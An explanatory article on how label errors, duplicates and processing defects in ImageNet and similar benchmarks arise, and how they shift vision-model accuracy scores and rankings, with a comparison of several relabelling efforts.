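# How label errors, corrupted files and inconsistent metadata in public image benchmarks distort the evaluation of vision models

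## What an image benchmark consists of and where defects enter

An image benchmark is a fixed, public collection of pictures, each with a label giving the correct answer. Researchers run a vision model (a program that identifies what an image shows) on the pictures and publish the percentage of its answers that match the labels. Because everyone uses the same pictures, the percentages of different models can be compared, but defects in the pictures or labels make that comparison less reliable.

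The best-known benchmark of this kind is ImageNet-1k. The ImageNet project, introduced in 2009, set out to illustrate most English nouns, and its full database holds more than 14 million photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly competition on a subset with 1,000 classes, such as goldfish, ambulance and volcano. People now use the name ImageNet-1k for the 2012 version of that subset. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on ImageNet-1k is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, and most researchers still compute it with the 2012 labels.

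### The parts of a release

Someone who downloads ImageNet-1k gets, first of all, image files. They have no uniform size, though most are colour photographs of around 500 by 400 pixels. Each training and validation image has a label, which in the data is only an integer, the class number. A class list turns the number into words: in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, the documentation of a widely used copy, 23 stands for "vulture" and 999 for toilet paper. The classes come from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets and gives each set an identifier and a short definition. Those identifiers and definitions travel with the images as metadata, along with properties of the files such as width, height and colour mode. (Benchmarks for object detection also supply a box around each object, and their usual score is average precision, which rewards finding the boxed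 objects and penalises boxes that match none.)

The release also divides the images into 1,281,167 for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers never published the test labels, because they did not want people to tune models to them. Teams had to send their predictions to a server that accepted a limited number of submissions. The validation labels are public and can be used without limit, so most papers report accuracy on the validation set, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. In practice, the validation set, which has 50 images for each class, therefore serves as the test set.

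The remaining part is the code that loads all this into a program, and the people who wrote it usually didn't build the dataset. Hugging Face's version assigns class numbers by sorting the WordNet identifiers, opens each image file only when a user asks for it, and returns −1 as the label of every test image. It also includes a patch that repairs some corrupted test images, so a copy from elsewhere may hold different files under the same name.

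### Collection and labelling

ImageNet-1k has separate classes for "tiger cat" (number 282) and "tiger" (number 292), but some tigers are labeled as tiger cats. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports many such errors in both the training and validation sets. It estimates that nearly a quarter of the "tiger cat" training images show tigers, based on the predictions of a model that had not learned from ImageNet's labels.

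ImageNet's organisers chose the classes first and then searched for images of them. Their own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), describes how they queried several image search engines with the WordNet synonyms of each class. To get more images, they added words from the parent class ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Each image was provisionally labelled with the class used in the search. A search for "tiger cat" can easily return a photo of a tiger, which would then have the wrong provisional label.

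Collection can introduce other defects. The same photograph may appear in both the training and validation sets, and Kisel and colleagues show pairs that match pixel for pixel. Images may also represent their class poorly. Of the 50 validation images for "planetarium", 34 show one building in Buenos Aires. The two sets also differ in origin, because the organisers gathered the validation images up to three years after the training images and almost entirely from the photo site Flickr. The class "canoe" consists mainly of canoes in the training set but contains only kayaks in the validation set.

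Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then checked the candidate images. They saw the definition of one class, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidates, and were told to tick every image that contained an object of that class, ignoring clutter and other objects. Several workers judged each image, and it entered the dataset if a convincing majority had ticked it. The required majority varied by class. The organisers had at least ten workers vote on a first sample and used those votes to estimate how much agreement the class needed. "Burmese cat", for example, required more votes than "cat".

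Workers never chose among the 1,000 classes or learned what the other classes were. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, trace many of the dataset's systematic errors to this. For the tiger, the worker had to decide whether the picture contained "a cat having a striped coat" and could reasonably say yes. The worker was not asked whether "tiger, Panthera tigris" would fit better.

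To measure how much the form of the question matters, the same researchers took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and collected rival labels for each from the top predictions of ten models. They then asked new workers the original yes-or-no question about every candidate label. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the original. Even when they saw only one object, they often accepted several classes for it, sometimes as many as ten. They accepted substantially fewer when the researchers showed the candidates side by side and asked them to choose. The 40% is not an error rate, because the rival labels came from models' top predictions and many of the images contain more than one object. But it suggests that when a search engine mixed up two similar classes, the human check mostly failed to remove the error.

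Lack of expertise made this worse. ImageNet-1k has 24 breeds of terrier, which few people can tell apart. More than a quarter of its images show wild animals, yet its makers consulted no wildlife experts, according to *Bugs in the Data* (2022), a review of the wild-animal classes done with ecologists.

The organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors, a precision of 99.7%, but Volkov and colleagues found that roughly 12% of the labels in the validation set were wrong. The choice of images can't explain much of this gap, because the organisers split validation and test images at random from one pool. The gap more likely comes from the question the reviewers had in mind. Someone who only asks whether a given label is acceptable will accept many "tiger cat" labels that someone considering the neighbouring classes would reject.

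The procedure also explains why a picture of many things has one label. Each image came from a search for one class, and workers were asked only about that class, so the label names what someone searched for, which may not be what a viewer sees first. Kisel and colleagues show a cluttered desk from the class "computer mouse" that also contains a keyboard, a printer, an iPod and objects of at least eight further classes. A worker who noticed the printer could not record it and was instructed to ignore it. In the sample that Tsipras and colleagues studied, 2,156 of the 10,000 images contained objects from two or more classes, and for 650 of those, most annotators chose an object other than the labelled one as the main object.

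The organisers had reasons for these choices. They wanted cluttered scenes for variety, and they could not feasibly ask untrained workers to choose among 1,000 classes for over a million images.

### Storage, download, decoding and resizing

Once the workers have accepted the tiger image, it is stored as a compressed file with the label 282. Hugging Face's label list starts at 0, while the official test server requires class numbers that start at 1, so a script that confuses the two gives the wrong class for every image. Class names can also be confused, because ImageNet-1k has one class for the bird called crane and another for the machine, which the dataset card lists as "crane_1". Compression can remove detail that a model needs.

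Downloading can leave a file missing, cut short or damaged. Decoding, the step that turns a compressed file into a grid of pixels, may fail or may produce pixels in a colour format the model was not designed for. Two decoding programs can also produce slightly different pixels from the same file. A typical model accepts only one input size, often a square of a few hundred pixels a side, so the evaluation code then shrinks the photograph and usually keeps only the centre. A small object may blur beyond recognition, and an object near the edge may be cropped out while its label remains.

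Defects from these later steps, such as a damaged download or an unusual resizing method, affect one laboratory's copy of the benchmark, whereas a wrong label, like the tiger's in ImageNet-1k, affects everyone who evaluates on it. Two laboratories can therefore report different scores for the same model without either knowing why.

### Prediction by three families of model

What happens next depends on the model, and the three families that researchers compare on ImageNet arrive at an answer in quite different ways.

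A supervised classifier learns from the benchmark's own training labels. It scores each of the 1,000 class numbers and predicts the one with the highest score, so it doesn't need class names. EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02 are supervised classifiers, and EVA-02 has the best ImageNet-1k accuracy in the comparisons by Volkov and Kisel's group. Because the organisers labelled the training images by the same search-and-confirm procedure, a supervised classifier can learn the biases of that procedure, including labelling some tigers as tiger cats.

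An image–text model, such as CLIP or SigLIP, learns from images paired with text. To classify an image, it converts the image and all 1,000 ImageNet class names into lists of numbers and picks the name whose list is closest to the image's. Because it can do this without any ImageNet training, it depends on the wording of the class names and cannot distinguish between two classes that are both called "crane".

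A multimodal language model accepts an image and answers in free text, as a chatbot does. Somebody has to turn that text into a class before there is anything to score, and Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared the common ways of doing so:

- The prompt offers a handful of class names, one of them correct. This makes the task easier and inflates the result.
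- The prompt lists all 1,000 names. Models then sometimes reply with a name that is not on the list, and earlier studies counted every such reply as wrong.
- The prompt has no list, and the evaluator looks for the class name closest in meaning to the reply.

For some models, the score depends heavily on whether the model is given the list of class names and how replies outside that list are counted. The researchers compared these options on the same 31,250 validation images with the original labels. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 43.4% when it was given the full list and replies outside it were counted as wrong, 52.7% when those replies were matched to the nearest class name, and 62.0% when it was given no list. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, matching the replies added only one point. The ranking of models can also change. InternVL3.5 scored 64.1% and Qwen3-VL 63.9% under the strict rule, but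 once replies outside the list could count, InternVL3.5 scored 64.3% and Qwen3-VL 66.7%.

### Comparison with the label

The last step is to compute the score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's best guess counts as correct. With the original labels, a guess counts if it equals the one stored class number. The validation set has 50,000 images, so each is worth 0.002 percentage points and 500 make one point. Recht and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 82.5% to 83.2% for a model that scored 82.9%. That interval accounts for chance in which images the test set contains, but not for errors in the labels.

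The ImageNet competition also used top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if any of the model's top five guesses matches the label. This was partly to avoid penalizing models for naming a different object in a picture that contains several. Tsipras and colleagues found that the metric avoids most of these penalties but gives too much credit on pictures of a single object, where four of the five guesses may be wrong.

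A model that answers 292 for the tiger image is correct but is scored as wrong, while one that answers 282 is scored as correct. The image has a wrong label, meaning one that names nothing in the image. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives other examples, such as a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Some wrong labels take investigation to find. Volkov and colleagues corrected a "Saharan horned viper" to a sidewinder, a near-identical snake, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

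An incomplete label correctly names one object in an image but omits others. The desk does contain a computer mouse, but a model that answers "printer" is also correct and is marked wrong. Tsipras and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy was more than ten points lower on images with several objects for every model they tested, and that the gap nearly disappeared when they accepted the label of any object in the picture. The number of labels found to be incomplete depends on how closely annotators examine the images. Volkov and colleagues first told their annotators to mark every visible object, then dropped the rule when people began to find objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context.

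An image is ambiguous when it does not show which label is right. Kisel and colleagues give the example of a grey cat whose coat is too hard to make out to tell whether it is a "tabby" or a "tiger cat". In other cases the class list causes the ambiguity by separating "laptop" from "notebook" and "sunglass" from "sunglasses". On pairs like these, none of the models that Tsipras and colleagues examined did much better than chance at telling the two classes apart. Annotators can replace a wrong label or add to an incomplete one, but more careful annotation cannot separate classes that mean the same thing, so the evaluator has to accept either answer, merge the classes or leave the image out.

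## How wrong labels change a score and a ranking

Wrong labels cost a model credit for some right answers and give it credit for some wrong ones. A short formula gives the combined effect on top-1 accuracy. Let e be the label error rate, a the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled images, and m the share of the wrongly labelled images on which the model's answer matches the wrong label. Then:

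measured accuracy = (1 − e) · a + e · m

On a benchmark with 10% wrong labels, a perfect model scores 90%, because it classifies every correctly labeled image correctly and never matches a wrong label. A model can score higher only by repeating some of the errors. The share of wrong labels is the same for every model on a benchmark, so label errors can distort the ranking only if some models match the wrong labels more often than others. How much models differ in this depends on how the errors arose.

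### Random errors

Suppose someone picks a share e of the images at random and replaces each label with one of the other K − 1 classes, all equally likely. The mislabelled images are then no harder than the rest, so a model still recognises a share a of them and gets no credit for it. On the remaining 1 − a it gives some wrong answer, which matches the random label one time in K − 1. So m = (1 − a)/(K − 1), and the formula becomes:

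measured accuracy = a · (1 − eK/(K − 1)) + e/(K − 1)

The last term is the same for every model, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. The measured gap between two models is therefore the true gap multiplied by 1 − eK/(K − 1), and their order stays the same. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 10% wrong labels, this factor is almost exactly 0.9. Models with true accuracies of 90% and 88% score 81.0% and 79.2%, so a gap of 2 points becomes 1.8. The order would reverse only if more than 99.9% of the labels were wrong.

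This is one reason some researchers worry little about noisy labels. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, even argues that a benchmark builder with unreliable annotators should collect only one label per item. A rough calculation makes this plausible. With a budget of 50,000 labels and annotators who are wrong at random 10% of the time, one label each for 50,000 images preserves 1.8 points of the 2-point gap. Three labels each for 16,667 images, settled by majority vote, leave about 3% of the labels wrong and preserve 1.94 points. But the smaller test set has 1.7 times the sampling error, so the single labels separate the two models better.

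Real errors are not spread evenly over 999 classes; a tiger is far more likely to be mislabelled as a tiger cat than as a toaster. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) allow for this in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They assume that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the image's true class, and that within every class the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. Under these assumptions, they prove that, given enough images, no classifier can score above 1 − e, an always-correct classifier reaches that maximum, and any classifier whose score approaches the maximum must also approach perfect accuracy.

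The theorem covers only the top of the scale, and two imperfect models can still be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose 30% of tiger images are labelled "tiger cat". One model recognises 90% of tigers and calls the rest leopards, so it scores 63% on these images. Another recognises only 88% but calls the rest tiger cats. It scores 65.2%, because 30% of its mistakes match the wrong labels.

### Errors that a model can learn

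A supervised classifier can repeat label errors more often than this, because its training labels share the biases of the test labels. If it learns which kinds of tiger photograph tend to be labelled "tiger cat", its m rises well above chance, while its accuracy on other images need not fall. Beyer and colleagues concluded that some of the progress on the original ImageNet labels came from fitting the quirks of the labelling procedure. *AlleNoise* (2024), a text-classification benchmark with real labelling mistakes, includes a direct measure of m, the share of predictions on mislabelled, unseen items that match the wrong label.

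Once m differs between models, the better one can lose. In this example 10% of the labels are wrong:

| | a | m | Points from correct labels | Points from wrong labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 81.0 | 1.0 | 82.0% |
| Model B | 88% | 35% | 79.2 | 3.5 | 82.7% |

Model B scores 0.7 points higher than Model A, although it does worse on the correctly labelled images. It probably does worse on the mislabelled images too, since at most 65% of its answers on them can be right, compared with 90% of Model A's.

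More generally, the weaker model overtakes the stronger one when e times its advantage in m exceeds (1 − e) times its disadvantage in a. With 10% wrong labels, its advantage in m must be more than 9 times its disadvantage in a, and B's is 12.5 times. With 1% wrong labels, it would have to be more than 99 times, so only nearly tied models could swap places. A and B would tie at an error rate of 7.4%.

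### Sampling error and paired comparison

A gap of 0.7 points could also be due to which images happened to be in the test set. If researchers tested A and B on separate sets of 10,000 images each, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about ±1.1 points, so the lead could easily be chance. With 50,000 images per set, the margin would be about ±0.5 points.

But researchers nearly always test both models on the same images, which makes these margins too wide. The margins are calculated as if A's mistakes were independent of B's, when an image that one model gets wrong is usually one the other gets wrong too. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images; independent mistakes would have given 62%. *Why do classifier accuracies show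 linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) examines how often the weaker of two models is right where the stronger is wrong, using the same 66 models. This happened less often the more accurate the stronger model was.

A paired comparison ignores the images that both models get right or both get wrong, and counts how many of the rest each model gets right. Suppose exactly one of models A and B is right on 15% of 50,000 images, or 7,500. If B leads by 0.7 points, it is right on 3,925 of these and A on 3,575. If a coin toss decided which model was right on each image, B's count would fall between 3,665 and 3,835 95% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the lead. With 10,000 images, the same lead would mean B was right on 785 of 1,500, just inside the 95% range of 712 to 788 expected by chance. The 95% margins on the accuracy gap are therefore about ±0.3 points for 50,000 images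 and ±0.8 for 10,000, and they narrow as the share of images that only one model gets right falls.

Pairing does not correct the labels. The test checks whether B would also beat A on more images labelled in the same way, and B would. Adding images makes the wrong verdict look more certain. A careful researcher who would call the result a draw with 10,000 images would declare B the winner with 50,000.

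### The first broad survey of wrong test labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) were the first to study how often this happens in practice across many benchmarks, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They examined ten widely used test sets: six of images, three of texts and one of sound clips. They flagged suspicious items with confident learning, which looks for labels that a model's predictions contradict, and then had people check those items.

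Five Mechanical Turk workers saw each image next to examples of two classes, the one in the original label and the one the model predicted, and said whether the image showed the first, the second, both or neither. If fewer than three workers chose the original label, the researchers counted the label as an error. Each check took about five seconds, and the whole exercise cost $1,623.

| Image test set | Images | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
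|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs, 256 classes) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw (doodles from an online game) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 5.1 million (estimate) | 10.12% |

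The workers checked a sample of 2,500 flagged QuickDraw drawings, and the researchers extrapolated from it to estimate the dataset's error rate. The text and sound datasets had error rates between 1.1% and 3.9%, and the average across all ten datasets was 3.3%.

These rates are too low in one respect, because the workers reviewed only the items that the method had flagged. The researchers then had experts review 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them unflagged. The experts spent 67 seconds per image, longer than the workers had, and found errors in 16% of the unflagged ones. From this, the researchers estimated that close to 20% of the validation set is mislabelled.

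In another respect the rates are high, because Northcutt and colleagues also counted an image as an error when most workers said it showed both classes. The original label is then incomplete rather than wrong. Such images make up 597 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors and more than half of the errors the experts found among the unflagged images. Without these images, the label error rate calculated from the researchers' numbers is about 10%, not far from the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found when they relabelled everything.

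### The ranking experiment

The same researchers then tested whether the errors affect rankings, using 34 publicly available supervised ImageNet classifiers. For 1,428 of the confirmed errors, most workers had agreed that the model's suggested class was right, so the researchers switched the label to that class. They dropped the other 1,488, for which they had no single clear answer. The overall ranking of the 34 models stayed essentially the same.

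On the 1,428 corrected images alone, however, the ranking changed a lot. NASNet-large, a big network, fell from first place on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network with 18 layers, rose from last place to first. The appendix gives m, the share of wrong labels that a model repeated, as 6.5% for ResNet-18, 13.5% for its 50-layer relative ResNet-50, and 19.6% for NASNet-large. The three models gave the corrected label for 82.4%, 73.7% and 66.3% of the images respectively.

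We would expect this pattern if stronger models are better at learning systematic errors. It did not change the overall ranking because the 1,428 images make up only 2.9% of the remaining test set, so NASNet-large's 13-point advantage over ResNet-18 in m amounts to about 0.4 points of total score.

The researchers tested the effect of more label errors by keeping all 1,428 corrected images and randomly removing more and more of the images that had been labelled correctly from the start. This raised the share of originally mislabelled images from 2.9% towards 100%. When the share reached 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels, but the larger models still scored higher on the original labels. Someone using the original labels to choose a model for a dataset this noisy would therefore have unknowingly picked the less accurate one. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtook the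 larger VGG-19 after the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 5 percentage points.

The abstract describes the ImageNet result as a rise of "just 6%", but this means six percentage points, which triples the share of mislabelled images. Reaching that share from the real validation set would require removing about 69% of the correctly labelled images.

### Is "destabilize" the right word?

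The title led some readers to think that correcting the benchmarks had overturned their rankings. VentureBeat's *MIT study finds systematic labeling errors in popular AI benchmark datasets* reported that larger models performed worse than smaller ones once ImageNet and CIFAR-10 "were corrected for labeling errors". That is true only on the small group of images whose labels changed. The study found that rankings on the existing benchmarks were stable. It forecast unstable rankings for a hypothetical, noisier benchmark, and that forecast holds only if such a benchmark would contain more images like the 1,428 images.

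These images may not be typical, because an image entered the group only if a model's prediction contradicted its label and the workers then agreed with the prediction. Wrong labels that models tend to predict were less likely to be flagged, so the measured values of m are probably too low. The corrected label was also always one that a model had predicted (a ResNet-50 for ImageNet), which may favour models with similar predictions.

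The reversal within the group also arises partly because a model gives one answer per image and can't match both the old label and the new one. Most of the 34 models gave one or the other on more than 80% of the images, so those that matched more of the old labels had to match fewer of the new. The negative relationship disappeared in top-5 accuracy, where a model's five answers can include both labels. The CIFAR-10 result is based on 18 images, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7.

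Model size also does not fully explain the results for ResNet-50 itself. The researchers tested two copies of it, from the software libraries PyTorch and Keras. On the corrected labels, the PyTorch copy ranked second of 34 and the Keras copy ranked 28th. Both have the same architecture, so something other than size must account for much of the difference.

How to interpret the 9% depends on which copy of ResNet-50 it refers to. The two lines cross where ResNet-18's lead on the corrected images balances ResNet-50's lead on all the others. On the corrected images, ResNet-18 led the PyTorch copy of ResNet-50 by 8.7 points and the Keras copy by 15.6. For the lines to cross at 9%, ResNet-50's lead on the other images can have been only 0.9 points with the PyTorch copy or 1.5 with the Keras copy. But PyTorch's ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 usually score about six points apart on ImageNet, which would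 put the crossing at around 40%. The 9% therefore probably refers to the Keras copy, and if so, it is due as much to that copy as to wrong labels.

### Later evidence

Later work mostly supports the finding that rankings hold, at least among similar models. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, had experts label 40,000 images with every class that applied. Models' top-1 accuracy on the original labels had an almost perfectly linear relationship with their accuracy on the new ones.

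*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tests the effect of real label errors on a benchmark that has many more of them. The benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, consists of images that a CLIP model repeatedly failed to classify, and about 32% of those taken from ImageNet have no correct label. Guo removed the images that show none of the 1,000 classes and scored 103 models on the rest, accepting only classes that human annotators had found in the picture. By Guo's figures, between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining images still had a wrong original label. The best model lost 13% of its original successes because it had named something that wasn't in the picture, but it gained about as many new ones, and its score rose by one point. The old and new rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.93, where 1 means identical orders, so roughly 3 or 4 pairs of models in every 100 changed places. Models in the top ten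 moved by at most two places.

So even a high error rate may not change a ranking much, as long as the models repeat wrong labels at similar rates. The 34 models of 2021 had all learned from ImageNet's training labels, but today's comparisons include models that haven't, and their m can be quite different. We can estimate m from the work of Kisel and colleagues, who relabelled 31,250 of the validation images and report how often each model's answer matches both the old and the new labels. Subtracting that share from the original score leaves the answers that matched only the old label. All of these fall on 2,972 images (9.5%) that show some ImageNet class but not the one in the old label.

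| Model | Source of its class knowledge | Original score | Estimated m | Points from these wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet training labels | 90.1% | 61% | 5.8 |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | ImageNet training labels | 85.3% | 55% | 5.2 |
| DINOv3 | labels of the 11 most similar training images | 84.2% | 54% | 5.1 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | text from the web | 84.1% | 48% | 4.5 |
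| GPT-4o | text and images, with all 1,000 class names in the prompt | 76.4% | 38% | 3.6 |

These values are far higher than those of Northcutt and colleagues, as expected, because this relabelling didn't start from images on which a model had contradicted the label. They are still rough. Where the new label is wrong, a correct answer counts as a repeated error. A model that is less accurate overall, such as GPT-4o in this test, will also match fewer labels, right or wrong. The most informative comparison is between DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which have almost the same original score. DINOv3, which looks up ImageNet's training labels, repeats about 6 points more of the wrong labels. But SigLIP 2 repeats nearly half of the wrong labels without having used the training labels, so many of the errors must be confusions that any model or person might make.

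EVA-02's score is hard to explain unless the model reproduces some of the benchmark's wrong labels. Including images that show no ImageNet class, 13.8% of the 31,250 images have a wrong label, so a model that never reproduced one could score at most 86.2%. EVA-02 scores almost four points higher than that.

Differences of this size can reverse a close ranking. EfficientNetV2-XL leads the largest SigLIP 2 by 1.1 points on the original labels but trails it by 0.6 on the corrected ones. On the 26,933 images whose original label the annotators confirmed, the two models differ by fewer than ten correct answers when naming any object in the picture counts as correct. Nearly all of SigLIP 2's lead on the corrected labels comes from the 2,972 images whose original labels were wrong.

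Volkov and colleagues found the same reversal when they extended the relabelling to the whole validation set. On the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class, EfficientNetV2 led the largest SigLIP 2 model they tested by 87.1% to 86.7% with the original labels, but trailed it by 88.2% to 89.0% with the corrected ones. If the two models differ on about 15% of images, as the average pair did in Mania and colleagues' study, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is a little over 0.3 points. EfficientNetV2's original lead is about that size and might be chance, while SigLIP 2's lead on the corrected labels is more than twice the margin.

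## ImageNet's labels after relabelling

How sure we can be that SigLIP 2 beats EfficientNetV2 depends on how reliable the corrected labels are. Since 2020, several groups have relabelled all or part of ImageNet's validation set, and they disagree about which original labels are wrong. They also differ in who did the labelling, what the labellers saw and which answers counted as correct.

### Relabelling from model suggestions

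To create their Reassessed Labels (ReaL), Beyer and colleagues used model predictions to shortlist possible classes for each image. They started with 19 models and had five computer vision experts label 256 images as a reference. They then found a subset of six models whose predictions still included 97% of the experts' labels, with an average of 7.4 classes per image. The researchers kept the original label where all the models' predictions matched it, so people checked only 24,889 of the 50,000 images.

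Five crowd workers saw each of these images next to up to eight suggested classes. For each class they answered yes, no or maybe, and were told to say yes only when they were 95% sure. The researchers then combined the answers, allowing for how often each worker seemed to err. For animals, which crowd workers often cannot tell apart, the researchers counted the original label as a sixth vote. This left 46,837 images with at least one label, and the other 3,163 were removed from the test. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of the image's labels.

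By the ReaL labels, the original labels are right for 90.0% of the remaining images. Two classifiers from 2020, Noisy Student and BiT-L, already did slightly better, with 90.6% and 90.5%. Progress on the original labels had also become a weaker sign of progress on ReaL. Each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models that Beyer and colleagues tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

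Shankar and colleagues relabelled 20,000 of the validation images in the same year, using experts instead of crowd workers. For each image, a panel of three marked every class predicted by any of 70 models as correct, wrong or unclear. Scores on these labels are high, partly because the scoring is lenient. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which follows Shankar and colleagues' recommendations, leaves out images the panel found problematic and counts answers marked unclear as correct. It then averages accuracy over classes.

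Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B made on Shankar and colleagues' labels, where it scored 96.3%. The five researchers could see the model's answer, its confidence and the earlier panel's verdicts, and they settled disagreements by discussion. In one photograph, the model had answered "taxi" for a car, though only its yellow paint suggested it was one. The researchers identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of that city's taxis online and ruled the answer correct.

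The reviewers concluded that 298 of the 676 answers marked wrong were not clear mistakes, because the answer was right or debatable or the label itself was at fault. This raised the model's score to 97.9%. The 70 earlier models had never given 221 of these answers, so nobody had reviewed them, and 140 of the 221 were right or exposed a faulty label. A stronger model then gave 198 more new answers, of which 92 were also right or exposed a faulty label. Relabellings built from older models' predictions, including ReaL, therefore mark some of newer models' right answers wrong because nobody has checked them.

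The panel reviewed only answers that counted as wrong, so the review could raise a score but hardly lower it. When a model repeats a wrong label, the answer counts as correct and nobody examines it. This also affects the comparison with people. On a sample of 1,000 images with the revised labels, ViT-3B scored 97.8% and the best human 97.4%, although that person still led on object classes, 99.0% to 98.1%.

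### A check by wildlife experts

For *Bugs in the Data*, Sasha Luccioni and David Rolnick recruited 20 annotators with expertise in particular groups of animals, whereas none of the panels described above consisted of zoologists. The experts checked whether the label matched the animal in all 13,450 validation images from the 269 wild-animal classes, at a total cost of almost $10,000. Two or three experts judged most images, and the original label was kept if they tied.

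"Bugs in the Data: How ImageNet Misrepresents Biodiversity" found that 12.3% of the wild animal images in ImageNet's validation set were mislabelled. The rate was lowest for birds, at 7%, and highest for reptiles, at 27%, and in five classes it was above 90%. Many of the errors come from ambiguous names. The kit fox is a species, but a kit is also a young fox of any species, and 92% of the images in the "kit fox" class show young foxes of other species. "Goldfinch" refers to a bird of Europe, Africa and Asia, but most of the images in that class show the American goldfinch.

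Whether a label is wrong sometimes depends on how one defines the class. Only 2 of the 50 "black-footed ferret" images show that endangered species, and nearly all the others show pet ferrets, so the experts counted 48 errors. Kisel and colleagues rename the class "domestic ferret", which makes most of the same labels correct.

### Two relabellings from Prague

Kisel and colleagues, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, published a relabelling of 625 classes in March 2026. They left out most wild animals, which their annotators could not reliably identify, but kept the dog breeds. The annotators had to label every ImageNet object in an image or state that there was none, and they saw a model's top 20 predictions as a reminder of the possible classes. As with ReaL, a prediction that matches any of an image's labels counts as correct. The researchers also accept either of two classes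 that mean the same thing, and count every answer as correct on the 1,345 images (4.3%) that show no ImageNet class.

The annotators then rechecked the images whose original label they had replaced. For each image, they saw four proposed labels in random order, without their sources: the original label, the first-pass label and the predictions of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2. On images with a single label, GPT-4o's prediction differed from the first-pass label about half the time. In half of those cases, the annotators decided that the first-pass label was completely wrong. By that count, roughly a quarter of the single-label corrections were mistakes.

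In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues, from the same group, released ReImageNet, which covers all 50,000 validation images. Seven trained annotators, again with access to model predictions, drew boxes around the ImageNet objects that stood out at first sight. A prediction counts as correct if it matches any of an image's labels. The score excludes images with no ImageNet class, which previously counted as correct for every model.

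About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. The annotators found multiple classes in 33.3% of the images. Only 57% of the validation images show exactly one class and have the correct label for it, as a test with one right answer per image requires.

### Why the estimates range from 6% to 20%

Both ends of the range come from Northcutt and colleagues, who confirmed errors in 6% of the validation set and estimated that close to 20% was mislabelled. The table below uses counts from Volkov and colleagues to apply one rule to all the earlier relabellings. An original label is wrong if the relabelling does not accept it for the image or accepts no class at all.

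| Relabelling | Images | Original label wrong | No accepted class | Several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 4.5% | 2.3% | 18.3% |
| Northcutt and colleagues (only flagged images checked) | 50,000 | 4.6% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 12.1% | 3.8% | 33.3% |
| Kisel and colleagues | 31,250 | 13.8% | 4.3% | 37.9% |
| ReaL | 50,000 | 15.4% | 6.3% | 14.9% |
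| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 18.0% | 3.2% | 21.6% |

The second column is included in the first, so ReaL's 15.4% contains the 6.3% of images for which its raters accepted nothing.

Northcutt and colleagues' low figure leaves out the images that their method did not flag. At the rates their experts found, those images would contain about three quarters of all the errors. Their high figure includes incomplete labels, but is about 10% without them.

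The annotators' task makes a large difference too. Shankar and colleagues' panel judged each predicted class separately and could accept several for the same object, while Tsipras and colleagues' crowd workers had to choose one label per object. An untrained person choosing between two similar terrier breeds will often pick the wrong one, which makes a correct original label look like an error.

Tsipras and colleagues' workers replaced the original label on 1,327 images that they thought showed a single class. EVA-02's prediction matches the workers' choice on 16% of these images, but ReImageNet's annotators accept its prediction on 77% of those that show an ImageNet class. Since EVA-02 tends to predict the original label, many of the labels that the workers rejected were probably right.

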